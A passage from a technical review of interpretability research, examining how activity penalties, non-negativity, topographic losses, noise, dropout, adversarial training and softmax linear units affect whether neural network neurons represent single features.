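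However, if we split e₁ and e₂ into positive and negative parts, the cost is also 2/3. In this example, the energy cost therefore no longer favours separation, though it doesn't favour mixing either. For nonlinear layers, the argument relies on experiments.

### When factors depend on one another

The constant that a mixed neuron needs depends on which combinations of factors occur. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* derives the exact condition under which linear networks separate the factors. For example, suppose the pair (e₁, e₂) is always (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), each equally often. The factors are uncorrelated, but they are never extreme together. With one neuron per factor, each neuron needs a constant of 1 and the total penalty is 3. Rotating the neurons by 45 degrees, so that each mixes both factors, reduces each constant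 to 1/√2 and the total penalty to 2. Conversely, two correlated factors will still separate if every combination of their extreme values sometimes occurs.

The same study tested this in nonlinear networks. In one task, the network received a picture with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Different neurons represented the two answers when the network had a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, but not without these constraints. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers from the training data led many neurons to represent both, while other changes that made the answers just as dependent on each other had less effect.

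In a linear autoencoder, removing one data point changed the best solution from neurons that each represent one feature to neurons that mix features. The solution is this sensitive partly because the network is assumed to reconstruct every input perfectly. If the network is allowed to make errors, it ignores very rare combinations of feature values.

Most features in images and text are absent from most inputs, and for such features the energy penalty protects unevenly against sharing a neuron. The following calculation is not in either paper. Suppose "dog" and "aeroplane" each occur in one input out of twenty, independently and at a strength of 1. If each has its own neuron, the average penalty is 0.1. If they share a neuron with opposite signs, the neuron needs a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, so it is active on almost every input and the average penalty rises to about 1.1. This strongly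 discourages the kind of sharing that persisted in the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues.

But if the features share the neuron with the same sign, the penalty is only 0.105. The difference comes entirely from the one input in 400 that contains both. An energy penalty alone therefore does little to prevent a neuron from firing for two rare, unrelated features. Whether they separate depends mainly on whether the task requires the network to distinguish them.

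### Tests in trained networks

Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs that mixed six independent factors. With non-negative activations and penalties on activity and weights, the neurons came to represent single factors. When the researchers removed any one of these three constraints, the neurons still mixed several factors. The weight penalty keeps the network from simply shrinking its activations.

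They then trained networks with five hidden layers. When the inputs were a linear mixture of the factors, every layer separated the factors. When they cubed each input value first, only the later layers did. They suggest that the early layers have to undo the nonlinear distortion, and so can't represent the factors in the linear form that the theory assumes.

They also used Shapes3D, a collection of synthetic pictures with six known factors. The network was a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder often used to separate factors. Adding a ReLU to its compressed representation raised the score for how well single units matched single factors. All these tests used small networks and data with known factors.

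An L1 penalty on activations did not separate the six continuous factors. The argument that L1 penalties align features with neurons requires sparse features, and these factors are always present. For the two uniform factors above, without the non-negativity constraint, a 45-degree rotation lowers the average sum of absolute activations from 1 with separate neurons to 0.94. In another experiment, Whittington and colleagues used six categories, only one of which was present at a time, and both the L1 penalty and their own constraints gave the categories separate neurons.

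### Non-negative contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels. The network learns to give similar outputs to altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops, and dissimilar outputs to different pictures. The usual measure of similarity is the dot product, which stays the same if we rotate all the outputs together, so the outputs have no privileged basis.

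Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, passed the outputs through a ReLU before comparing them. Most rotations would make some outputs negative, which the ReLU prevents. Positive and negative products also can't cancel, so two pictures have zero similarity only if no output is active for both. Training the network to give different pictures dissimilar outputs therefore encourages each output to be zero for most pictures, without a separate activity penalty.

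Their theory assumes that the pictures belong to hidden classes and that there is one output per class. If every class has at least one picture that belongs to no other class, the best solution gives each class its own output. That solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the outputs.

In trained networks, about 90 per cent of the outputs were zero for any given picture, compared with almost none in ordinary contrastive learning. The pictures that activated an output were also more likely to come from the same class. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each output carried about a picture that the other outputs did not. On ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the scores were:

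| Outputs included | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked output | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The improvement was thus large for the leading outputs but almost absent when averaged over all outputs. In one example, 86 of the 512 outputs were zero for every image. Wang and colleagues could revive such outputs by using GELU's gradient during training while keeping ReLU's output values. This helped on two datasets of small images, but plain ReLU worked better on ImageNet-100.

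The most active outputs also held most of the useful information. When Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the 512 most active outputs, it was as accurate as one trained on all 2,048, at 68.9 per cent. A classifier trained on 512 random outputs was 64.3 per cent accurate.

The ReLU did not reduce accuracy. In the standard test on ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 68.7 to 69.4 per cent with a simple classifier, and from 77.3 to 79.2 per cent when the whole network was fine-tuned. However, these figures come from an earlier layer than the one with the added ReLU, because the earlier layer usually works better for classification. The study provides good evidence that non-negativity can make the final outputs of a real image model clearer, but it doesn't show the same for the hidden layers.

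### A penalty on differences between neighbours

A topographic penalty arranges the units of a layer on a grid and encourages neighbours to have similar weights. It is inspired by the brain, where nearby cells tend to respond to similar things. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) introduced a version called TopoLoss, which rewards similarity between each layer's grid of weights and a blurred copy of that grid. They trained image and language models with TopoLoss and found that activations varied along fewer dimensions when the grids were smoother.

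Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, a workshop paper, tested whether such a penalty makes a network easier to interpret. They use the name TopoLoss for a different formula:

L = L_CE + α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖².

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, wᵢ is the list of weights of unit i, and the sum covers all pairs of neighbours on the grid. Ranka and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks, on ImageNet-100. They set the strength α to 0, 0.1 or 1 and trained three networks from different random seeds for each value. In each block, they applied the penalty to the attention projection, a layer that combines the results of the attention mechanism.

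They scored single neurons using entropy over the 100 classes, rescaled so that 1 means a neuron responds to one class and 0 means it responds equally to all. To study groups, they took 20 classes and found the 16 units that each class activated most strongly. They ran the network on a picture from another class, replaced these 16 activations with those from a picture of the chosen class, and measured how much the network's score for the chosen class changed. They divided this change by the change from replacing 16 random units.

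| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Neuron selectivity | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Effect of the 16 units relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average grid distance between the 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Dimensions that hold 95% of the variance | 167 | 158 | 142 |
| Active autoencoder features per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |

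Neuron selectivity did not change meaningfully. A score of 0.234 corresponds to a neuron that responds equally to about 34 of the 100 classes. But the causal weight of the 16 units rose with each increase in α.

### How far the results go

At the highest strength, accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower, and a less accurate network might differ in other ways too. This is a serious problem for the result from the sparse autoencoders. Across the nine networks, differences in accuracy accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the number of active features. Accuracy and α are also hard to separate, because all the networks with the strongest penalty are in the less accurate group. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would help, but Ranka and colleagues leave that for future work.

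The autoencoder result has other weaknesses. The paper describes an autoencoder that keeps 32 features active at a time, yet it reports more than 1,100 active features per token. With so many active, the autoencoder was hardly separating them. The number of active features fell by 11 per cent, but the number of dimensions that held 95 per cent of the variance fell by 15 per cent, so the result isn't evidence that superposition decreased.

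Accuracy is less of a concern for the causal result, because the ratio had already risen to 2.27 at α = 0.1, where accuracy was no lower than in the baseline. But the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests. That test counted 60 combinations of class and network as independent, although there were only three networks for each strength. A test on averages for the three seeds gave a p-value of 0.082.

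It's also unclear whether the grid contributed to the increase. Ranka and colleagues call the 16 units a topographic cluster, but they chose them by activation, not position. Random units would be 10.62 grid steps apart on average, and even at α = 1 the chosen units were only slightly closer together than that. At α = 0.1, the ratio rose even though the units were not measurably closer together than in the baseline.

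One possible explanation is that the penalty made the strongest activations larger compared with the rest, so that replacing them had more effect. The random groups don't control for this, so a better test would compare adjacent units with scattered units of similar activation. In a smaller four-layer network, trained from only one seed per penalty strength, the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1.

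The lack of change in single neurons is also hard to interpret, because class-based scores count a neuron as mixed if several classes share its feature. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes one such neuron in an image classifier, which responds to beds. Removing it barely changed overall accuracy, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that their score could miss shared features, such as textures and parts.

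An average over all units can also hide changes in the few that matter for a class. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) therefore scores only the 50 units with the largest estimated effect on each class.

The choice of layer may matter even more. The attention projection in a vision transformer has no activation function, so there is little reason to expect features to align with its individual units. A feed-forward layer, where Deb and colleagues applied their loss in transformers, would be a fairer place to look for monosemantic neurons.

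### Clearer groups of unclear neurons

The formula itself gives little reason to expect monosemantic neurons. Two neighbours with identical weights incur no penalty, even if both mix the same two features. Suppose the weights for "dog" and "car" have length 1 and are at right angles. If three neurons in a row represent dog, dog and car, the penalty is 0 + 2 = 2. If the middle neuron instead has the average of the dog and car weights, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The penalty therefore favours a mixed neuron at the border between two features.

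A group of neurons can still become easier to study. Here are two ways for four neurons to represent four features:

| Neuron | Scattered | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog + car | dog + car |
| 2 | car + tree | dog − car |
| 3 | tree + boat | tree + boat |
| 4 | boat − dog | tree − boat |

In both arrangements, every neuron mixes two features equally, so scoring neurons one at a time gives both arrangements the same result. In the scattered arrangement, we need all four neurons to recover "dog", which equals ½ × (neuron 1 − neuron 2 + neuron 3 − neuron 4). In the grouped arrangement, we need only two, because "dog" equals ½ × (neuron 1 + neuron 2). By replacing the values of those two neurons, a researcher can change what the network represents about dogs and cars without affecting trees or boats.

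Ranka and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that selectivity describes one neuron at a time, while replacing activations tests what several neurons do together. But their ratio measures only how strongly the 16 units affect the chosen class. To show that the units form a self-contained group like the pairs above, they would also have to show that replacing their activations has little effect on most other classes.

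## Noise, dropout and adversarial training

Perturbing a network during training has an effect similar to adding a penalty term to the loss, because the network has to find weights that still work when its inputs or activations are slightly wrong. Researchers have added random noise, switched neurons off at random (dropout) and deliberately altered inputs to cause mistakes (adversarial training). Nobody designed these methods to produce monosemantic neurons, and each can either encourage or discourage them.

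### Noise on the inputs

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to remove noise from images. They added a random number with standard deviation σ to each input value, and the network had to reproduce the clean input. Their main network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons. They trained it on CIFAR-10, using either the pixels or 256 numbers that another image network had computed from each image.

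An older analysis, valid only for weak noise, treated noisy training as a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. Networks trained with that penalty alone did not develop sparse activity, so Bricken and colleagues worked out the effect of noise without the approximation. If r is the error on one output without noise, and ξ is the change that the noise causes in that output, the expected squared error is

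r² − 2r E[ξ] + E[ξ²],

where E means the average over the noise. The last two terms depend on how much noise each hidden neuron passes on. Bricken and colleagues found that they reward three things: neuron sparsity, a wide activation margin and specialised weights.

Sparsity helps because a silent neuron blocks most noise. If noise shifts a neuron's weighted input by a typical amount s, a neuron far above its threshold passes on the whole shift, so its activation has a mean squared disturbance of s². For a neuron whose input would be −2s without noise, only rare upward jumps get through, and the disturbance falls to about 0.006s².

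The margin is the distance between a neuron's input and the threshold at zero. Near the threshold, ReLU passes on increases in the input and cuts off decreases, so noise raises the average activation. For noise with standard deviation s, the rise is 0.4s at the threshold but less than 0.01s at a margin of 2s on either side. The best neuron is therefore well below the threshold for most inputs and well above it for the rest.

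Enlarging a neuron's incoming weights doesn't widen this margin, because the noise grows in the same proportion. The weights have to match a pattern that is strong in some inputs and absent from most. Training with noise also pushes neurons to differ from one another. Two active neurons with similar incoming weights receive nearly the same noise, so their errors add up in the output, while the errors of neurons with perpendicular weights partly cancel.

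The trained networks behaved as this analysis predicts. The neurons' biases became negative, and stronger noise made them more negative up to a limit. The biases and the lengths of the incoming weight vectors each converged to a common value, so roughly the same number of neurons fired for every picture. When the networks trained on pixels with enough noise, many neurons learned to detect edges, or spots that contrast with their surroundings.

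Jermyn and colleagues found similar negative biases in monosemantic neurons, and then trained networks that had such biases from the start. Bricken and colleagues suggested that noise could be another way to remove polysemanticity, but they measured how often neurons fired, not how many features each one represented. Their illustration of the edge detectors shows the 125 neurons, out of 10,000, that a noisy picture of a car activated most strongly, so the sample is not representative.

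### What noisy training cost

Noise makes the task harder while it is present, and the reconstructions became worse as it increased. The more useful comparison is after Bricken and colleagues had removed the noise and continued training:

| Network and task | Noise (σ) | Active neurons compared with the baseline | Performance compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, classifying CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 45% instead of 66% | 94.3% accuracy instead of 93.4% |
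| Three hidden layers, classifying CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 10 | Fewer in the second and third layers | Equal or up to 1% better |
| Small language model with three blocks | 3 | 6%, 2% and 13% instead of 17%, 18% and 30% | No significant difference |
| AlexNet, classifying CIFAR-10 | 1.5 to 10 | Fewer, because many neurons were dead | 62% accuracy instead of 82% |

A dead neuron never fires, so a layer with many of them is effectively a smaller layer. Dead neurons accounted for the sparsity in AlexNet and, with the Adam optimiser, in the network with three hidden layers. Changing the optimiser solved the problem in that network. Reducing the number of dead neurons in AlexNet did not restore its accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suspected that AlexNet's convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in a picture, were incompatible with noisy training.

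The language model was trained with noise injected before every feed-forward layer. Only the strongest noise, with a σ of 8, significantly affected its performance, and the model had no dead neurons. When noise was added only before the second or third layer of the network with three hidden layers, the network enlarged the weights and biases of the preceding layers, which made the noise small relative to the activations. This resembles how a network can avoid an L1 penalty by shrinking its activations.

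Sparsity also depended on the activation function. ReLU, GELU and ELU generally produced sparse activity, while sigmoid and tanh did not. Sigmoid and tanh flatten out at both ends, so a neuron can suppress noise by being strongly on as well as by being off.

### Noise inside the hidden layer

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons, like an L1 penalty, can cause incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe both as ways to preserve the sharing of neurons between features that the random starting weights create. The effect of noise depends on the shape of its distribution as well as its strength.

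Suppose each hidden neuron receives independent, symmetric noise with variance σ² and excess kurtosis κ. The output for a feature with weights W₁, W₂ and so on then has noise W₁ξ₁ + W₂ξ₂ + …, where ξ₁ is the noise on the first neuron. If the encoding has length 1, this sum has variance σ² however many neurons the encoding uses, so the variance doesn't push training toward using one neuron rather than four.

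The next quantity that describes the noise is its fourth cumulant, which compares its tails with those of a normal distribution with the same variance. At the output, this is

κσ⁴ΣW⁴,

where ΣW⁴ is the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. An encoding on one neuron has ΣW⁴ = 1. An encoding spread evenly over four neurons has weights of 1/2, so ΣW⁴ = 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. Spreading an encoding makes the noise at the output more like a normal distribution, whether the original tails were light or heavy.

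The tails matter because of the ReLU at the output. The output for an absent feature should be zero, and the ReLU removes any noise that leaves it negative. If the output would be exactly zero without noise, half of the noise's variance gets through whatever its shape. But if a negative bias or negative interference holds the output below zero, only large upward jumps get through, and lighter tails produce fewer of them. For an output held at −σ, the expected squared errors are:

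| Noise on each neuron | Excess kurtosis | Encoding on one neuron | Encoding on four neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +σ or −σ | −2 | 0 | 0.063σ² |
| Normal distribution | 0 | 0.075σ² | 0.075σ² |
| Usually zero, but +3σ or −3σ one time in nine | 6 | 0.222σ² | 0.106σ² |

In the first row, noise on a single neuron can raise the output at most by σ, to zero, which causes no error. With four neurons, the noise values all push upwards one time in sixteen, which raises the output by 2σ and causes an error of σ². Noise with negative excess kurtosis therefore favours encoding a feature on one neuron, and noise with positive excess kurtosis favours spreading it out. If the noise is weak, the output for a feature that is present stays well above zero, so its error depends only on the variance of the noise.

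When the kurtosis is negative, the force on each weight is roughly proportional to the cube of the weight. Large weights therefore grow proportionally faster than small ones, which produces another winner-take-all dynamic, with the same kind of collisions as under an L1 penalty.

The effect is weak early in training. An encoding with random weights on 1,024 neurons has a ΣW⁴ of about 0.003, so the noise at the output is almost normal whatever its original shape. Normally distributed noise, the most common choice, has κ = 0, so it doesn't favour concentration through this mechanism at any stage. Noise with positive kurtosis avoids these collisions, but only by spreading each feature over many neurons, which doesn't help a researcher who wants each neuron to have one meaning.

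The equations of the toy model also imply that noise can directly favour sharing a neuron between features. Suppose "dog" is present and "aeroplane" is absent but has its own neuron. Noise on that neuron adds σ²/2 to the expected error at the aeroplane output. If aeroplane instead has a weight of −1 on the dog neuron, the dog's activation holds the aeroplane output near −1, and weak noise can't raise it above zero. Sharing therefore gives a slightly lower loss, provided the two features don't occur together. With the L1 penalty alone, the two arrangements had equal loss.

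Kurtosis also appeared in the theory of Scherlis and colleagues, but there it described the input features, and heavier tails favoured sharing. In the argument about neural noise, κ describes the random disturbance to each neuron. A network can have heavy-tailed features and light-tailed noise at the same time. The small online experiment on L1 and L2 penalties also compared uniform and heavy-tailed noise, but it scored the directions of an autoencoder, so it doesn't test the prediction about neurons.

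### Why dropout rewards redundancy

Dropout is noise whose size depends on the activation, since switching off a neuron that was already silent changes nothing. This alters the calculation. Suppose each neuron is off with probability D, and training multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − D) to keep their average unchanged. In the same toy model, the output for a present feature then has a variance of

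D/(1 − D) × ΣW⁴.

Under dropout, the variance of a feature's output depends on the sum of the fourth powers of its weights on the neurons. With 50 per cent dropout, a feature on one neuron has an output of either 0 or 2 instead of 1, so its expected squared error is 1. If the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, the error is 1/4. Dropout therefore pushes the network to spread each feature over several neurons.

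These neurons do not have to be polysemantic. A layer with 16 neurons can give each of four features four neurons of its own. A layer with only four neurons can't, but it can still spread every feature over all of them:

| Neuron | Dog | Car | Tree | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| 4 | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

Every neuron responds to all four features, but the four columns are at right angles, so the features don't interfere when all the neurons are on. Dropout disturbs this arrangement and causes some false outputs. Even so, with 50 per cent dropout and one feature per input, the total expected error is 0.625, compared with 1 when each feature has a single neuron. With 16 neurons and no sharing, the error would be 0.25, so in this calculation dropout favours polysemantic neurons only when the layer is too narrow to give each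 feature several neurons of its own.

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) presents a more general argument, which treats a layer as a channel that carries information and dropout as damage to the message. Suppose a layer could carry an amount of information C without dropout. If its code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction D of what arrives, and only C(1 − D)^N remains after N layers. A redundant code can repair the damage at each layer and carry C(1 − D) through all N layers. With 20 per cent dropout and ten layers, these amounts are 0.11C and 0.8C.

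Marshall and Kirchner expect moderate noise to discourage monosemantic neurons. In their account, a code with one neuron per feature loses a feature whenever that feature's neuron is off. A code in superposition also loses information, because it has no spare capacity for correcting errors. The code that withstands noise has overlapping, redundant activity, and its neurons are polysemantic.

Marshall and Kirchner also expect a code without noise to be hard to read. If a feature is absent from 95 per cent of inputs and takes 32 bits to describe when its value is known, an ideal code would use about 0.06 dimensions per feature by their formula. They argue that for some tasks, any efficient method would fail to decode such a code in almost every case. Redundancy makes the code less dense, but they leave open whether it makes the layer as a whole easier to interpret.

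Their experiments measured redundancy and did not count polysemantic neurons. In an image autoencoder, they calculated how much of a layer's variation lay along each of its main directions, since a code is redundant if most of its variation lies along only a few. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 80 per cent, the variation generally became more concentrated, and random combinations of a layer's activations captured more of the variation in the input. In another test, an autoencoder trained with dropout did not lose information at the exponential rate that a code without redundancy would. These results support the claim that networks learn redundant codes, but the claim about neurons rests on the theory.

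*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which dropout made part of a network easier to decode. The study matched output neurons to the classes they represented by comparing patterns of incoming weights. This matching was 100 per cent accurate for networks trained with dropout and 38 per cent for those trained without it, although both performed their task almost equally well. However, the positions of input neurons in the picture were easier to recover without dropout. The study measured relationships between neurons, so an output layer could score well even if the hidden neurons were polysemantic.

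### How dropout can reduce superposition

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found that redundant encoding reduces superposition, though it might seem likely to increase it. They divide their autoencoder-based count of effective features by the number of neurons to get ψ, and define superposition as ψ above 1.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, trained at many levels of feature sparsity. The values they obtained through autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. The absolute numbers are less reliable. When the autoencoder's L1 penalty was weak, larger autoencoders kept finding more features by splitting existing ones. For one early feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper gives about 5,600 effective features in one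 place and about 10,000 in another. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks analysed in the same way, and treat their findings on dropout as exploratory.

The dropout experiment used networks with 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden neurons, trained on three parity tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. The dropout rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of 10 points. The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50 per cent, and most sharply in narrow networks.

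They suggest that copies of important features take up capacity, so the network drops less important features. This is consistent with Marshall and Kirchner's argument. Suppose a layer of four neurons first represents dog, car, tree and boat on one neuron each. If the features are equally active, the layer has four effective features, no superposition and no polysemantic neurons. Under dropout, the layer might keep only the dog and car columns from the earlier table. The number of effective features then falls to two and ψ falls from 1 to 0.5, but each of the four neurons now responds to both remaining features.

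Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, and a network that solves its tasks less well may need fewer features for that reason alone. Bereska and colleagues did not count polysemantic neurons in this experiment, so the two studies are compatible, but neither has shown both changes in the same network.

The number of effective features can also change without any perturbation. When Bereska and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 53, the count dropped sharply as the network went from memorising examples to using a method that worked on new ones. In transformers trained on short sequences, the count settled at about 12 features for reversing and about 10 for sorting. When the researchers compressed these models into fewer dimensions than they had effective features, performance collapsed and ψ did not rise above 1. They think the models could not use superposition because their features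 are active on too many inputs. Since the count can fall without noise, a reduction in superposition during noisy training would be hard to attribute to the noise without a matching network trained without it.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network make a mistake. Adversarial training includes such examples in the training data, usually by calculating a harmful change to each input during training. The largest change allowed, ε, sets how strong the training is.

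Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition makes adversarial attacks easier. If the directions for "dog" and "car" overlap, a small change that activates many features slightly can add up to a large false signal for one of them. If so, training against attacks should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at some levels of feature sparsity. The models became more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so Gorton and Lewis conjectured that robustness depends on the pattern of overlaps as well as the number of features.

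*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) repeated the experiment in the same kind of toy model and examined the effect on features. The adversarially trained models represented fewer features across the levels of sparsity tested. They dropped the non-robust features, which help with ordinary inputs but can be disrupted by a small change to the input. In this account, superposition falls because the network represents fewer features, which is less useful for interpretability than representing the same features with less overlap.

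Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can also increase the number of effective features in image classifiers. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of small pictures of clothing. They varied the number of classes, the width of the networks and ε, which ranged from 0 to 0.3. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Compared with ordinary training, the effects were:

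| Networks | Effect on the number of effective features |
|---|---|
| Classifiers with two classes | Rose, to as much as twice the baseline |
| Classifiers with ten classes | Fell, by as much as 60% |
| Narrowest single-layer networks, MNIST | Fell for every number of classes |
| Widest single-layer networks, MNIST | Rose, even with ten classes |
| Early layers of ResNet-18 | Fell, by as much as 50% |
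| Deep layers of ResNet-18 | Rose, to as much as four times the baseline |

The single-layer networks ranged from 8 to 512 neurons, or from 8 to 64 convolutional filters. Bereska and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. Networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while those without it keep fewer features. This would also explain the toy-model results, because a toy model in superposition has more features than dimensions and so has no room for more.

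The evidence supports the general trend fairly well, but some results don't fit it. In some networks, the number of features rose when ε was 0.1, then fell below the baseline when ε was 0.3. Some two-class classifiers had fewer features than similar three-class ones. The trend across widths in ResNet-18 is based on four widths. The study also did not test whether neurons became easier to interpret. Doubling the number of effective features would make superposition worse in a narrow layer, but a layer with enough neurons could still give each feature its own neuron.

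We therefore can't infer how adversarial training affects single neurons from how it affects superposition. Whether networks with monosemantic features resist attacks and noise better is a separate question.

### Changing the noise during training

Like negative starting biases, noise might have a lasting effect even if it is used only early in training. Bricken and colleagues tested this by training networks with noise for 800 epochs, or passes through the data, and then reducing it steadily to zero over the next 800. Most networks stayed about as sparse as before, so sparse activity can persist without the noise. When the noise had been strong, some neurons died as it faded, but this did not harm performance in the network with one hidden layer.

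Other schedules have different aims. *Mollifying Networks* (2016) links the amount of noise to a moving average of the training loss. The noise is strong while the loss is high, so that training explores more possibilities, and falls to zero as the network converges. It fades faster in the lower layers. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) alternates P epochs of clean data with L epochs of noisy data to improve performance on clean, corrupted and unfamiliar inputs.

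No known experiment varies noise during training and measures monosemanticity. The toy model of Lecomte and colleagues suggests that the timing would matter. Once noise has moved the dog and aeroplane features onto the same neuron with opposite signs, removing the noise would not separate them, because the network already reconstructs every single-feature input perfectly. To prevent this sharing, a schedule would therefore have to change the noise before the encodings settle.

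## Activation functions and sparse connections in language models

Several groups have redesigned language models to give more neurons a single meaning. They have replaced the activation function, removed most of the connections, or divided very wide layers into parts that each process only some of the tokens.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the feed-forward layers of transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company. Their standard models used GELU, which multiplies a neuron's input by a number that depends only on that input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a number that depends on the whole layer:

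SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Exponentials grow quickly, so the neurons with the largest inputs take most of the total and suppress the others. In a layer with four neurons, the results are:

| Inputs | Softmax shares | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.95, then 0.02 each | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
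| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 each | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.48 and 0.02 in turn | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |

A feature that strongly activates one neuron keeps 95 per cent of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons keeps 25 per cent. The inputs in the second row are weaker, but four inputs of 2, which have the same overall length as a single input of 4, also shrink to a quarter. The suppression is more severe in a wider layer. With 1,000 neurons, a neuron that is active alone needs an input of about 7 to keep half its strength.

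SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but models that used it performed only as well as standard models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm after the activation function. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a layer's activations to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

With this addition, they trained models with about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each performed as well as a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Losses ranged from 1.6 to 3 and were mostly within 0.01 of the standard models' losses. Training slowed by less than 1 per cent. Results on standard tasks were also similar overall, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

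### How raters judged the neurons

Members of the team rated 60 random neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from the matching standard model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

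In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. With 60 neurons per model, a difference of 9 points is about as large as its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The larger improvement appeared in all four smaller models, so chance is an unlikely explanation there.

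Elhage and colleagues did not know why the largest model benefited less, but suggested that its neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts that a rater can't recognise in two minutes. They also rated a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so the activation function was not responsible for the whole improvement.

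Some neurons were very specific. One responded to numbers only when they counted people, and three others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. A neuron in the one-layer model responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a model with one layer, a neuron's outgoing weights show directly which tokens it makes more likely, and this neuron favoured fragments of random-looking text in mixed upper and lower case. This is better evidence than the passages alone, because it shows how the neuron affects the model's output.

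### Features that survive in small activations

LayerNorm can reverse the suppression SoLU is meant to provide. Suppose a feature is spread over the first two neurons of a four-neuron layer, giving inputs of (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU reduces these to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm then turns them into (1, 1, −1, −1). Inputs of (2, 2, 0, 0) give the same result.

The suppression lasts only while another neuron is strongly active. If the third neuron has an input of 4, the layer's inputs are (1, 1, 4, 0) and the final values are about (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60). The two neurons that represent the spread-out feature now have almost the same value as the silent fourth neuron. This example is not from the paper, but it matches the hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Under this hypothesis, features aligned with neurons dominate when present, and other features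 have a large effect only when the aligned features are absent.

To look for this second tier, one member of the team studied a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. He sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the team had noticed the same pattern in other neurons that seemed interpretable.

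LayerNorm also cancels the softmax denominator, because every neuron in the layer has the same one. The rest of the network therefore receives the same values it would if the activation function were x · exp(x). The competition between neurons changes the activations that researchers examine, but doesn't affect the model's output. The function's steep growth does affect the output. For example, 4 · exp(4) is about 80 times as large as 1 · exp(1), although the inputs differ only by a factor of 4.

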